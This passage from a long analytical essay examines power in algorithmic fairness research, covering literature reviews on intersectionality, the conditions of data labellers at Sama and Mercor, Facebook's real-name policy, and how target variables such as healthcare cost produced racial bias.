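Mathieu Molina and Patrick Loiseau propose a measure that limits how many people are likely to face serious discrimination. They write that an algorithm which discriminates against one person in a thousand "can be described as fair to an extent". This is reasonable as a statement about degrees, since wronging one person in a thousand is much better than wronging one in ten. But if a lender with a million customers used that algorithm, the thousand people it wronged could all belong to one small group. Crenshaw's argument is about groups whose injuries go unnoticed in a larger total.

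The reviewers also admire some papers. Harini Suresh and colleagues started from the fact that people hold unequal amounts of power, and built their tools with people who document feminicide, the killing of women because they are women. Angelina Wang and colleagues designed statistical methods meant to preserve what is distinctive about each combined group.

Ovalle and colleagues do not reject subgroup fairness, but they want researchers to explain how intersectionality shaped their methods, and peer reviewers to check that they have done so. They recommend that teams record their design choices for the whole pipeline at the start of a project and update the record as the design changes. They also want researchers to learn from the people a system harms, since a system may pass a legal audit and still treat them unfairly. In several recommendations, they ask research leaders to provide time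 and money for this work.

Most of this would take little effort, and a written record of design choices would help people find out later who made them. But the effect on power would be modest, because a hiring vendor could publish such a record, cite Crenshaw correctly and still keep sole control of the cut-off. Building systems together with the people they affect, as also advised, could shift power more, but only if those people can change the design or stop the project.

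### How much weight the figures can bear

With only 30 papers, the true share of the literature that mentions power could be anywhere between about 35% and 70%, even if the papers were a random sample. They were not random, because they came from one search on one website. The search term probably also made mentions of power more common in the sample than in fairness research as a whole. A paper that uses the word "intersectionality" has at least touched on a theory about power, which most fairness papers have no reason to do.

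Three annotators read 11 of the papers and agreed on 83% of their judgements. The other 19 papers had at least one annotator each, and agreement cannot be measured for any that had only one. Ovalle and colleagues acknowledge that some questions leave a lot to the reader's judgement and that a short conference paper does not record everything its authors considered.

The comparison is between 14 of the 22 papers that cite intersectionality scholarship and 2 of the 8 that don't. If citing made no difference, chance would still produce a gap this large about one time in ten. Researchers who already care about power are also more likely to cite Crenshaw, so the gap does not show that reading her changes how researchers work.

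Ovalle and colleagues also make some slips in their reporting. At one point they give 53% as the share of *citing* papers that mention power, but it is the share of all 30 papers, since 14 citing papers and 2 others mention it. They write that Mougán's paper and the one by Foulds and Pan cite no relevant literature, but their table marks both as citing it. Counting these two papers as non-citing would shrink the gap from 39 percentage points to between 20 and 35.

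The figures for stages of the pipeline are the least reliable. The table lists five papers that cover the full pipeline, but the text reports that 71% of them engaged with social context, which is impossible with five papers. The table lists ten on post-processing, and the text reports that 25% of these engaged with power, which would be two and a half papers. The 25% is possible if the reviewers counted only the eight post-processing papers for which the table lists no other stage. If they did the same for pre-processing, the finding that no such paper engaged with power is based on four papers and leaves out Buolamwini and Gebru's study of face analysis.

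A similar problem affects the claim that no engineering paper engaged with power. The table classes 11 papers as at least partly engineering, and one of them, by Foulds and Pan, mentions power in its abstract. Only one of the 11 is classed solely as engineering.

None of this undermines the main result. Nearly every paper compared combined groups, and about half never mentioned power, even though the papers were chosen for their connection to a theory of power. The finer comparisons are suggestions for a larger study.

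### What larger reviews add

*The Forgotten Margins of AI Ethics* (Birhane, Ruane and colleagues, 2022) analysed a much larger sample of 526 papers from FAccT and AIES, the two main conferences on AI ethics, from their founding in 2018 through 2021. Two people independently judged 91% of the papers from their abstracts, introductions and conclusions, and they agreed very closely.

The reviewers checked whether each paper dealt with real applications and people, discussed unequal effects on different groups, and named those groups. They did not count mentions of power. Over the four years, 40% of papers mentioned no effect on any group and another 31% mentioned unequal effects without discussing them in any depth, though the field was changing quickly.

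| | 2018 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers grounded in real applications or people | 41% | 59% |
| Papers that mention no effect on any group | 61% | 29% |
| Papers with substantial discussion of unequal effects | 12% | 37% |

Birhane and colleagues also looked at how researchers used ProPublica's study of the COMPAS reoffending scores. Many papers cited the study or used its data to show that a new method gave fairer predictions. Most of these did not discuss where the data came from, or what "reoffending" means when the police are more likely to treat some people as offenders. Exceptions included a study of racial bias in arrest records and an auditing toolkit designed with community organisers.

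Some of the review's categories involve a judgement about what good work is. The reviewers labelled a few papers "inadequate", including a mathematical study of affirmative action in college admissions whose authors had said they would not try to model past injustice. A reader who thinks a model may leave out history for a limited purpose would not accept that label. The counts of papers that name a group, or mention any effect at all, depend much less on such views.

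The conferences have also grown a great deal since then. According to *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026), they had published 1,775 papers by July 2025. Birhane and colleagues' sample includes less than a third of those papers and ends before most of them appeared.

Weinberg's survey collects 58 works from 2015 to 2021 by philosophers, lawyers, anthropologists and others, and sorts their objections to fairness research into nine themes. Several concern power directly, such as the lack of democratic say over how systems work, companies' use of fairness measures to avoid regulation, and data collection without consent. Weinberg included only works that presented themselves as critiques, and she selected and sorted them alone, so the survey is a good guide to the objections but cannot show how common the faults are. Her research had funding from a US government programme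 run with Amazon, whose call for proposals was written on the assumption that AI brings broad benefits. She gives this as an example of how power affects which research gets done.

*Fairness Across Fields* (Valença and de Souza Santos, 2026) compared 45 literature reviews from software engineering with 25 studies from the human sciences. All 45 engineering reviews defined fairness as the absence of discrimination in how a system distributes its results, and 19 also treated it as a formal property of the system. Only seven covered intersectional fairness as a metric. In the human sciences, 23 of the 25 studies described fairness as shaped by power and structural inequality.

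The contrast is partly due to how the studies were selected. One criterion for including a human-sciences study was that it criticised engineers' approaches to fairness, so a sociologist who was content with those approaches was less likely to be included. The engineering side consisted of reviews, which tend to repeat definitions that are already common. The figure of seven out of 45 is still informative, because the selection criteria did not disfavour reviews that covered combined groups.

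They also describe a harm that group comparisons are badly suited to finding. Several Uber drivers in Rio de Janeiro were killed after navigation software sent them through militia-controlled areas. Equal error rates for drivers of different races would not have prevented these deaths, because the software needed information about who controlled the streets.

### Whether newer research is different

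The newer reviews do not repeat Ovalle and colleagues' count of papers that mention power, so their evidence of change is indirect. *15 Years of Algorithmic Fairness* (Lenders and Oloo, 2024) classified 1,570 computer science and law papers by their titles and abstracts. The share that dealt with a specific field, such as health or employment, rose from 12% in 2016 to 28% in 2023. Papers that only tested a method on the COMPAS data were not counted in this share. The rise is some sign of growing attention to the places where organisations use models, and legal scholars contributed more to it than computer scientists did. Even in 2023, more than two-thirds of the papers treated fairness as a general problem.

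In the most recent large count of papers on race, *Whose Safety?*, Silva and Oduro (2026) used language models to classify the abstracts of 69,290 papers from ten conferences between 2020 and 2025. They found 254 papers that focused on race, 55% of them at three ethics conferences that published only 2.5% of all the papers. AI safety research grew from 0.5% to 6.4% of accepted papers over the period, and 8 of the 2,182 safety papers mentioned race.

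That last number depends on how the categories were defined. The classifier put each paper in one category, counting misalignment, misuse and catastrophic risk as safety and discrimination as ethics. A paper mainly about racial bias would have been counted as ethics even if its authors called it safety research. This problem does not affect the finding that work on race is concentrated at a few conferences, which is based on where the papers appeared. That finding suggests that researchers who publish at the main machine-learning conferences still rarely focus on race.

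There is little sign that the usual approach to intersectionality has changed. *Understanding and evaluating computer vision models through the lens of counterfactuals* (2025) distinguishes an additive model, in which disadvantages add up, from an interactive one, in which they combine into something new. It places most AI research, which measures predefined subgroups, closer to the additive model.

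*A Preliminary Framework for Intersectionality in ML Pipelines* (2025), by Turcios, Smith, Boyd and Brittany Johnson, comes closest to a sequel to Ovalle and colleagues' review. Turcios and colleagues read 23 papers and examined three in detail, using guidelines based on Crenshaw, Collins and the Combahee River Collective, a Black feminist group that described systems of oppression as interlocking before Crenshaw coined the term "intersectionality". All three papers followed the theory in some respects but not in others.

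Ovalle and colleagues had praised two of the three, a set of design workshops and the paper by Wang and colleagues, which they held up as an example of good practice. Reviewers who start from the same scholars can evidently judge the same work differently. A researcher who wants to satisfy them has no agreed standard to aim at, and a future count of papers that use intersectionality "properly" would depend heavily on who did the counting. Two readers are much more likely to agree on whether a paper mentions power at all, though that is a cruder question.

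## Who decides what counts as data

To learn how power affects a particular dataset, we have to follow the decisions people make in putting it together rather than count papers. Someone chooses what and whom to record, which categories to use and who will sort the records into them. In *Studying Up Machine Learning Data*, Miceli, Posada and Yang (2021) argue that research on bias neglects these decisions and the people who make them. The phrase "studying up" comes from Laura Nader, who wanted her fellow anthropologists to study elites as well as the people subject to them.

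### Footage from a pair of glasses

Meta trains its AI systems to interpret footage from its smart glasses using clips that people have labelled. According to Fortune (2026), the clips come from users who opt in to sharing data for AI training. The labellers worked in Kenya for Sama, an outsourcing company, and in February 2026 some of them told two Swedish newspapers what they had seen. The Next Web's *Meta cancelled the contract with the people who saw* reports that the clips showed people having sex, going to the toilet and handling bank details. One worker doubted that the people in the clips knew, "because if they knew they wouldn't be recording".

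A wearer who opts in cannot consent for the other people the camera records. A fairness researcher could check whether the clips include enough women or enough dark-skinned people, and Meta could fix any shortage by collecting more footage. But even a perfectly balanced dataset would have the same consent problem, and the extra footage might make it worse.

People tend to forget such decisions once a dataset is widely used. Denton, Hanna and colleagues (2020), in *Bringing the People Back In*, describe how this happens with benchmarks, the shared datasets researchers use to compare their models. Researchers come to treat a popular benchmark as neutral and a better score on it as progress, although its makers chose the categories for their own purposes. In Foucault's terms, those categories become the norm by which a model later examines everyone else.

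### What is a real name?

Miceli and colleagues begin with an incident from 2015, when Facebook cancelled the accounts of hundreds of Indigenous North Americans because, they write, its algorithm did not recognise their names as real. A researcher looking for bias would suspect that the algorithm had learned from too few such names and add more. Miceli and colleagues call this approach "not wrong" but insufficient. They also ask what a real name is, who decides, and whether Facebook needs a real-name policy at all.

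Journalists who covered the case described a less automatic process. *How White Separatists Disable Native American Facebook Accounts* (Bogado, 2015) draws on conversations with 42 Native users. A Facebook spokesperson told Bogado that the company relied on users to report fake names, and that staff then checked people's documents by hand. A user on a white supremacist page boasted of targeting Dana Lone Hill, a Lakota writer whose account Facebook had closed.

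Software did cause some of the trouble. Dezbah Bahee could not sign up under her first name, which is Navajo for "warrior" and appears on her birth certificate, because the program classified it as a nickname. More Navajo names in the program's data might have helped Bahee, but they would not have helped Lone Hill, because any user could report her and Facebook could then keep her account closed until she proved who she was.

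Many of these decisions were mistakes even by the company's own standard. In early 2015, Facebook asked people for the name they "use in real life", the one their friends call them and their identity documents would show. It later told Lone Hill that it had suspended her account by mistake. An outsider could therefore have measured bias here in the ordinary way, by submitting names from birth certificates and comparing how often Facebook refused Native and non-Native names.

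Facebook's choice of which identity documents to accept is harder to audit. Chase Iron Eyes, a lawyer, twice submitted his Standing Rock tribal identity card, which he can use to vote in North Dakota, but Facebook wanted a state identity card. An auditor would count the rejection as an error only if she accepted the tribal card as proof, and Facebook had already decided not to.

Personal connections also helped. Bogado (2015), in *Native Americans Say Facebook Is Accusing Them of Using Fake Names*, reports that Shane Creepingbear's case ended quickly after friends in the tech industry contacted Facebook. Lone Hill regained her account the day the article appeared.

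Facebook later made its reporting system harder to misuse. In *Improving the Names Process on Facebook*, Osofsky and Gage (2015), both managers at Facebook, announced that the company was testing a form that required people to explain why they were reporting a name, and another that let users describe special circumstances. This moved some of the burden of proof from the reported user to the person reporting them. But Osofsky and Gage also wrote that the policy itself was "not changing", and Meta's later rules still require the name people "go by in everyday life".

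Facebook justified its real-name policy by saying that people are more accountable under their own names and cannot bully others anonymously. A commentary published by The Open University accepts this as one reason but argues that the policy is mainly "about business". Being identifiable can also be dangerous. According to the digital-rights group EFF, Facebook had enforced the policy against human rights activists in Vietnam and Syria. Adding more Vietnamese names to a dataset would not help activists who need to hide their names.

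### Whether correcting labellers corrects the data

Miceli and colleagues make a similar case about the people who label data. They argue against a common approach in research, which treats labellers' opinions as a source of error and tries to detect workers with extreme views and adjust for them.

1. Researchers define bias as a distortion of the data from a true value.
2. Labels have no true value independent of the categories that someone has imposed.
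3. Labellers apply categories that clients and managers have set.
4. So correcting the labellers' bias leaves the source of the problem untouched.

Two labelling tasks help illustrate each step. In one, doctors label tumours in scans as malignant or benign, and a biopsy can usually settle which label is correct. In the other, workers label social media posts as offensive or acceptable, and no comparable test exists.

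Defining bias as distortion fits the tumour example well. If biopsies show that the doctors missed 20% of malignant tumours in women and 10% in men, we know how far their labels depart from the truth. With offensive posts, agreement among labellers is usually used as a substitute for truth. For example, *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) describes a study in which people labelled interview excerpts about vaccination. The researchers used four excerpts on which earlier labellers had agreed strongly to test whether new labellers understood the task. This is sensible for clear cases, but it makes the earlier labellers the standard for the later ones.

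Bias research also requires fewer assumptions than the premise suggests. The definition that Miceli and colleagues quote calls bias a "systematic distortion", but measures it by comparing one sample with reference samples from other sources. An auditor can find that young and old labellers mark different posts as offensive without claiming that either group is right. Some fairness metrics, such as equal selection rates, don't use a true value.

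Doctors decided what "malignant" means and could have defined it differently. But under the definition they chose, a label for a particular tumour can be wrong, whatever the client or the doctor would like it to be. Miceli and colleagues hold that data *never* represents an absolute truth, which is too strong if it implies that such a mistake is only a difference in worldview.

The premise is much more plausible for offensive speech. Suppose a post contains a slur that members of a group use among themselves. A labeller from the group may find the post friendly while an outsider finds it hateful. No further fact about the post settles who is right, so someone has to decide whose reaction counts.

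*AfriGuard* (2026) describes a dataset of safe and unsafe text in African languages, for which three native speakers labelled the text in each language. Where their agreement was low, the organisers told them so and asked them to review their labels carefully, without pointing out particular items. Agreement might rise after this because people correct mistakes or because they guess what the others would say, and the agreement score would look the same in both cases.

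**Whose categories labellers apply.** Miceli and colleagues studied data workers in Argentina and Venezuela, who label according to instructions from clients and managers. Workers on online platforms risk being banned if they don't follow these instructions. Doctors who label scans have more independence because their categories come from their profession, and they can tell a client that a scan is too poor to read. But the client still chooses which diseases to include and whether doctors can answer "uncertain".

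Instructions rarely determine every label. The *AfriGuard* labellers disagreed despite working from the same guidelines, so at least some of the variation came from the labellers themselves. Some workers on current models also write the standards. 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026) ("Their new job is teaching AI to replace them") follows professionals at Mercor, a company that sells training data to AI developers. Developers can use a computer to check whether code runs, but they have no objective test of whether advertising copy is good, so they pay professionals to write detailed criteria for good work. Those workers have more influence over the categories than the premise suggests, although the client still chooses the tasks and can cancel the project.

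Correcting labellers corrects the data when they introduced the fault, as when doctors overlook tumours that the agreed definition covers. It does not fix faults in the instructions. If a company's guidelines class every use of a slur as hateful, replacing prejudiced labellers with fair-minded ones will produce the same labels more consistently.

Researchers could test whether the choice of labellers or the instructions affect the labels more for a given task. They could give different groups of labellers the same posts and instructions, then give similar labellers the same posts with different instructions, and compare how much the labels change. Miceli and colleagues show that research on worker bias often omits the second comparison, but they do not themselves measure whether instructions matter more.

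### Better recognition and better surveillance

*Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) tested programs from Microsoft, IBM and Face++ that guessed a person's gender from a photograph of their face. The obvious remedy for the programs' errors on darker-skinned women is to train them on more photographs of these women.

Critics worry about the consequences of successfully adding missing faces to datasets. Leavy, O'Sullivan and Siapera (2020), in *Data, Power and Bias in Artificial Intelligence*, cite the sociologist Ruha Benjamin, who asks what it means to become easier to identify "in an unjust set of social relations". Denton and colleagues say that gathering more data from heavily surveilled groups may be a form of "predatory inclusion". Miceli and colleagues ask under what conditions people would collect and label the missing faces.

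The programs in *Gender Shades* did not identify anyone, so making them more accurate would not by itself help the police find a person. But the photographs used to improve them could also improve software that matches faces. Inaccurate matching does not protect people either, because a false match can lead the police to the wrong person. An accurate system avoids that mistake but makes it easier to track someone who attended a protest, for example. A dark-skinned woman may reasonably want her phone to recognise her and a police camera not to. The error rate is relevant to both wishes, but it is not enough to decide which to grant.

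When Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini retested the three companies' products in 2018, the error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. Products from Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not covered, misclassified 31.4% and 22.5% of darker-skinned women.

In 2019 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested 189 face-recognition algorithms. In tests that compared one photograph with another, false matches were often 10 to 100 times as common for Asian and African American faces as for white faces, depending on the algorithm. Some algorithms developed in Asia had no such gap between Asian and white faces, which suggests that training data may matter. Including more people in the data can therefore reduce these errors, but it also makes the worry about surveillance more pressing.

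### Who labels data for current models

Pay for data work now varies enormously. Koebler's *'AI Is African Intelligence'* (2026) reports that labellers in Kenya often earn just a few dollars a day, while PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) reports that recruiters have offered civil rights attorneys $400 an hour.

Expertise explains much of this range but probably not all of it. AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card* compares advertised rates for roles open to US residents. On 4 December 2026, the best-paying platform typically offered 4.35 times as much as the worst-paying one for the same kind of work. In law, medicine and finance, rates ran from $24 to $300 an hour, though a category that broad may contain very different jobs.

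Communications Workers of America's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* presents a survey of 160 US data workers. Their median pay was $15 an hour for 29 paid hours a week, or $22,620 a year if they work every week. Two-thirds spent at least three hours a week waiting at their computers for tasks, and only 30% were paid for such time. Three unpaid hours a week would reduce the typical worker's hourly rate to about $13.60.

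A union and an advocacy group ran the survey, and workers with grievances may have been more likely to respond, so the percentages may not hold for US data workers in general. Some of the answers bear directly on data quality. Of the respondents, 87% said they regularly received tasks for which they lacked adequate training. Among workers with an estimated time for each task, more than half thought it was often too short to do the task accurately. A researcher might attribute errors in these workers' labels to personal bias when haste caused them.

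Better pay does not necessarily bring more control. One of the Mercor workers, whom 凤凰网 calls Katya, applied after AI had taken over much of her work in content marketing. The advertised rate started at $45 an hour. She had to install monitoring software, and her managers never told her whose model she was training. The project stopped two days after she started, and the company later cancelled it. Her next offer came on a Sunday evening, with an introductory meeting scheduled for 45 minutes after she was to sign.

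bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) describes others in this workforce, including professionals facing layoffs, underemployed writers and recent graduates in a poor job market. People in that position can't easily refuse an instruction they think is wrong. Miceli and colleagues observed the same dependence among much poorer workers. A retired Venezuelan labeller had a pension worth one US dollar a month, and labellers in Argentina earned about $1.80 an hour. All of the Argentinian workers they interviewed were nevertheless proud of the work, which for many meant a first desk job after generations of informal cleaning and construction. Low pay by international standards can still be the best offer available, and this is part of what gives clients their power.

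Outsiders often know little about who did the labelling. *Decoding Alignment* (2025) compares Anthropic's disclosures over time. A 2022 paper described the labellers as US-based, 68% white and mostly university-educated. For Claude 3 and Claude 4, the company wrote that several "data work platforms" engage and manage the workers, and listed the kinds of task the workers do.

Small projects, at least, can disclose more. *GENDIS* (2026), which presents a dataset of YouTube comments from India, Kenya and Nigeria, reports its nine labellers' nationalities, backgrounds and pay rates. It gives the personal details only by country, so that readers cannot identify individual labellers.

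Less than two months after the Sama workers spoke to the newspapers, Meta ended its contract with Sama, which then issued redundancy notices to 1,108 staff in Nairobi, as Capital FM's *Sama to lay off 1,108 Nairobi staff after Meta contract exit* (2026) reports. Meta said that Sama did not meet its standards, which Sama disputes, and a Kenyan workers' organisation alleged that Meta was reacting to the disclosures, according to the BBC report quoted in Pixel Envy's *Dispute Over Fate of Kenyan Workers*. The timing fits the allegation but does not prove it. On either account, Meta could put over a thousand people out of work even though it did not employ them.

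Workers have tried to gain leverage by organising and going to court. Kenya's Data Labelers Association campaigns for better pay, mental health care and an end to strict non-disclosure agreements. A Kenyan court has ruled that outsourced workers may join unions and benefit from collective agreements at their workplace, according to Omelo and Nyarianya in *COTU hails landmark court ruling protecting outsourced workers*. The ruling should help them bargain with an outsourcing company, but a foreign client can still take its business elsewhere.

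Suing the outsourcing company has limits too, because workers who win damages may not collect them if the company is in liquidation. Workers have repeatedly sued Sama over low pay and psychological harm. Perrigo (2026) reports in *Former Meta and OpenAI Contractor Sama Liquidates, Citing Lawsuits* that the company was winding down and selling its assets in November 2026.

### What outsiders can measure

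Defenders of bias research can point out that Buolamwini and Gebru needed only a set of photographs and access to products that anyone could buy. They did not have to see the companies' training data or find labellers willing to break a non-disclosure agreement. Their result was specific enough for others to repeat, so researchers could check a year later whether the products had improved. A claim that a dataset reflects its makers' worldview is much harder to check, and a company can agree with it without changing anything.

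People who measure bias can also consider power. Gebru said in an interview quoted by Miceli and colleagues that biased training data was only part of the problem, and that it also mattered who has data and who has access to models. The error rates she measured gave critics a concrete reason to ask how the companies had chosen their data.

Some of the maker's decisions carry over into an audit of outputs. The programs in *Gender Shades* sorted everyone into two genders, so a program could score perfectly on the test while having no correct answer for someone who is neither. Other decisions leave no trace in the outputs. An auditor could have tested the AI in Meta's glasses on thousands of photographs without learning that labellers in Nairobi were watching people undress. The public found out because the labellers talked to journalists.

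## Who chooses what a model predicts and optimises

The client who sets the labellers' categories usually also decides what the finished model will predict, known as its target variable. Every later accuracy test measures the model against that target, so a hiring model trained to predict supervisors' ratings can pass its tests while reproducing any prejudice in those ratings. Black and colleagues identify three decisions in problem formulation: what the model will predict, which inputs it may use and which cases it will cover.

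### How a good lead became a credit score

Passi and Barocas (2019), in *Problem Formulation and Fairness*, describe how a company chose a target for its model to predict. One of them spent six months as a data scientist at a large US e-commerce company and interviewed its staff. A subsidiary, which they call CarCorp, collects the details of people who want a car loan but have poor credit or little credit history, and sells them to car dealers as "leads". CarCorp wanted to improve the quality of its leads so that dealers would keep buying them.

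Staff disagreed about what made a lead good. Some thought it depended on the person's salary, and others on whether the dealer had the right car in stock. They eventually agreed that a good lead was someone the dealer could finance. Dealers approve loans in different ways, so the task became matching each person with the dealer most likely to approve their loan. That required records of past approvals, which few dealers shared because they had little reason to.

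The team turned to credit scores instead. US law prevented CarCorp from getting exact scores from credit bureaus without each person's consent, but it had approximate score ranges for about a tenth of its leads. Market research and word of mouth suggested that a score above 500 greatly improved the chance of a loan. The team therefore set out to predict which of the other leads had scores above 500. The score was a proxy for a dealer's decision, which was a proxy for the ability to get a loan, which was in turn a proxy for the lead's quality.

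The models did little better than chance, and one of the ranges, 476 to 525, included people on both sides of the line. The team considered buying more data from Experian, a credit bureau, but could not tell whether the data would help without buying them. Two months later the company halted the project.

The two versions of the task would have treated borrowers differently. Matching gives most people some chance of reaching a dealer, but it reproduces the dealers' past preferences, including any prejudices. The cut-off might introduce dealers to people they usually passed over, but someone with a score of 480 might never reach a dealer, even one who had lent to similar people before. Which version is fairer depends on whether we care more about giving people access to loans or about not repeating existing bias. The team did not discuss this. It switched versions because data was missing,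 and the law and the price of a dataset limited what it could try next.

This is a single project, which Passi and Barocas chose because it showed the process clearly, though they saw similar dynamics in other projects at the company. It suggests that the power to set a target can be spread among people who never meet. The project manager set the aim, but the dealers helped to determine the target by not sharing their records. The borrowers supplied the data but had no say in the target. CarCorp's customers were the dealers, so the borrowers' interests were never on the agenda, as in Lukes's second dimension of power.

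### Spending in place of illness

In health care, a target that most of the industry thought sensible put Black patients at a disadvantage. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, studied a commercial program that US health systems used to choose patients for "high-risk care management", which gives people with complex illnesses extra help such as dedicated nurses and more appointments. By industry estimates, such programs scored about 200 million people a year.

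The researchers had records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015. Unusually for outsiders, they could see the program's inputs, its scores and its target, as well as what later happened to the patients. The hospital automatically put forward patients with scores in the top 3% and asked doctors to consider anyone above the 55th percentile.

The program did not use race. It predicted what a patient's care would cost in the following year, and did so about equally well for Black and white patients. Among patients in the top 5% of scores, care cost an average of $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for white patients. But at the score that led to automatic referral, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and white patients had 3.8. Black patients also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and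 anaemia than white patients with the same scores.

The scores misjudged illness because the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients. For the same number of chronic conditions, the difference averaged $1,801 a year. Lack of insurance cannot explain this, since all the patients were insured. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that poverty made it harder for some patients to reach a clinic or take time off work, and that distrust or doctors' prejudice also reduced care. They cite a trial in which Black patients took up more preventive care when researchers randomly assigned them to a Black doctor.

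Their paper gives several easily confused estimates of what a correction would achieve. In one simulation, they replaced healthier white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the Black share of automatic referrals from 17.7% to 46.5%. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) credits that increase to changing the target from cost to illness. But the researchers tested that change separately, by training three new models in the same way, and found a smaller effect.

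| Target of the new model | Black share of the top 3% | Top 3%'s share of all costs | Top 3%'s share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Predicting illness instead of total cost nearly doubled the share of Black patients in the top group. The models differed less on the ordinary measures of performance, which may be why cost seemed an adequate proxy. Black and colleagues recommend checking a target by testing whether it predicts related outcomes. Cost predicts illness for patients as a whole, so an analyst would have to repeat the check for each group to find the problem.

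Doctors corrected very little of it. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have made that share 18.3%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health from each band of scores would have made it 26.9%.

The manufacturer chose to predict cost, and different managers might well have done the same. The Society of Actuaries had compared ten widely used programs by how well they predicted cost, and non-profit hospitals and government agencies built similar tools. Insurance claims record costs in a convenient form. Government Technology's *NY Regulators Probe for Racial Bias in Health-Care Algorithm* (2019) also explains that newer contracts with insurers made hospitals bear some of the financial risk of expensive patients. Care management exists partly to save money, so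 cost was a reasonable target for the organisations paying for it, though a worse one for patients who needed help but had received little care in the past.

### What happened after the study

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on its own data for almost 3.7 million patients and confirmed the result. By one measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. When the researchers and the company experimented with a target that combined predicted health with predicted cost, the excess fell by 84%, to 7,758. The researchers hoped to include such improvements in a future version of the product.

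In October 2019, New York's financial and health regulators told UnitedHealth Group, which sold the program as Impact Pro, to show that the program was not discriminatory or stop using it. The company replied that its cost model was "highly predictive of cost, which is what it was designed to do". The regulators objected to using past spending to decide who needed care, not to the accuracy of the cost predictions.

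A 2024 federal rule applies bans on discrimination to the tools health providers use in decisions about patient care (Crowell & Moring, *HHS Applies Discrimination Prohibitions to Use of Automated and Non-Automated Patient Care*). Providers must also make reasonable efforts to identify tools with inputs that measure race, sex or certain other traits, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from them (DLA Piper, 2024). Impact Pro did not use race as an input, so a hospital's search could miss it, although the general ban might still apply. The duty falls on hospitals, which usually buy these tools and do not choose what they predict. A federal court struck down parts of the wider regulation in 2025, but the parts described in LeadingAge's *HHS No Longer Enforcing Prohibition Against Gender Identity Discrimination* (2026) do not concern decision tools.

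Researchers now use the case to test methods for finding bad targets. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (2025) presents a tool that compares possible targets using records of only 1,024 patients. *Where Is a Prediction Model Miscalibrated, and for Whom?* (2026) uses synthetic patient data to look for small groups whose illness the score inaccurately reflects. These methods could make the fault easier to find, but only after someone has thought to compare the score with illness.

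### Merit as the owner defines it

UnitedHealth judged its program by the company's own aim. Kasy and Abebe (2020), in *Fairness, Equality, and Power in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, argue that many fairness metrics do the same. In their model, the owner of a system selects people so as to maximise

E[W(M − c)]

Here W is 1 if the owner selects a person and 0 otherwise, M is the person's "merit", c is the cost of selecting someone, and E is the average over everyone the owner considers. For an employer, M could be the revenue a worker brings in and c the wage, so the formula gives the average profit per applicant.

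Merit in this sense can be quite different from what an applicant would call merit, and can include being wealthy and undecided about where to study. Passi and Barocas describe how some US universities used predictions to get the most from their financial aid. Instead of giving one poor student a full scholarship of $20,000, a university could offer $5,000 each to four wealthier students who would otherwise go elsewhere. Those students would pay the rest of their fees, bringing in $240,000 over four years.

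Each person the owner selects adds M − c to the average and each person rejected adds nothing, so the best policy is to select everyone whose merit M exceeds the cost c. An owner who cannot observe merit uses the best available estimate instead.

Suppose that merit is either 1 or 0, that the cost lies in between, and that the owner can predict merit perfectly. In the earlier example of two groups of 100 applicants, 50 people in group A and 20 in group B are suitable, and the employer hires exactly those 70. Everyone hired from either group is suitable, so precision is 100% in both and predictive parity holds. Predictive parity would still hold if group B had fewer suitable people because its schools were worse or earlier employers had refused to train its members.

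The argument holds only if merit has two values. With more levels, the average merit of the people hired can differ between groups even when prediction is perfect. Another common requirement, that people of equal merit have equal chances, would still be met. The requirement of equal selection rates would not, since the employer hires 50% of group A and 20% of group B. Kasy and Abebe criticise metrics that refer to merit and set equal selection rates aside.

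Kasy (2024), in *Algorithmic Bias and Racial Inequality*, gives the example of a company that promotes the employees it expects to add most to profits. It passes over two Black employees because its model predicts that one is likely to have children and the other to care for elderly relatives, which might make them less available outside regular hours. An economist using such metrics finds no discrimination because the system maximises profits as intended. Kasy calls replacing the interests of disadvantaged groups with the owner's an "ideological sleight of hand".

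Kasy also argues that the conflicts between fairness metrics, and between fairness and profit, vanish when profits are maximised. This is true only when the owner can predict merit almost perfectly. An employer that makes the best use of ordinary application data may still face all of these conflicts, as Kasy and Abebe acknowledge in an earlier paper.

The health study is the best reply to their criticism, because Obermeyer and colleagues used an ordinary fairness metric to challenge an owner's objective. They tested the algorithm's calibration, meaning whether patients with the same score had the same outcomes. It passed when the outcome was cost but failed when the outcome was illness. Using a fairness metric therefore means accepting the owner's aim only if the auditor measures merit as the owner does. But the researchers could substitute another measure only because a hospital let them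 link the scores to medical records, and most commercial systems are closed to outsiders. They also did not ask whether the programme should help more than a few per cent of patients.

### Fairer hiring, less equal lives

Kasy and Abebe's second complaint is that fairness metrics measure only treatment inside the system. In their example, an employer receives a subsidy of 1 for each member of a disadvantaged group it hires. Applicants are split equally into four types, by whether they belong to the advantaged or disadvantaged group and whether they are suitable for the job. Members of the advantaged group start with an outcome, such as income, of 1, and members of the disadvantaged group start with 0. Getting the job adds 1 to either. The employer knows who is suitable, and values a suitable worker at 1 and an unsuitable one at 0. The cost of hiring is between 0 and 1.

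| Applicant | Income without a job | Result with subsidy | Result after abolition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advantaged, suitable | 1 | Hired: 2 | Hired: 2 |
| Advantaged, unsuitable | 1 | Rejected: 1 | Rejected: 1 |
| Disadvantaged, suitable | 0 | Hired: 1 | Hired: 1 |
| Disadvantaged, unsuitable | 0 | Hired: 1 | Rejected: 0 |
| Average income | 0.5 | 1.25 | 1 |
| Variance of income | 1/4 | 3/16 | 1/2 |

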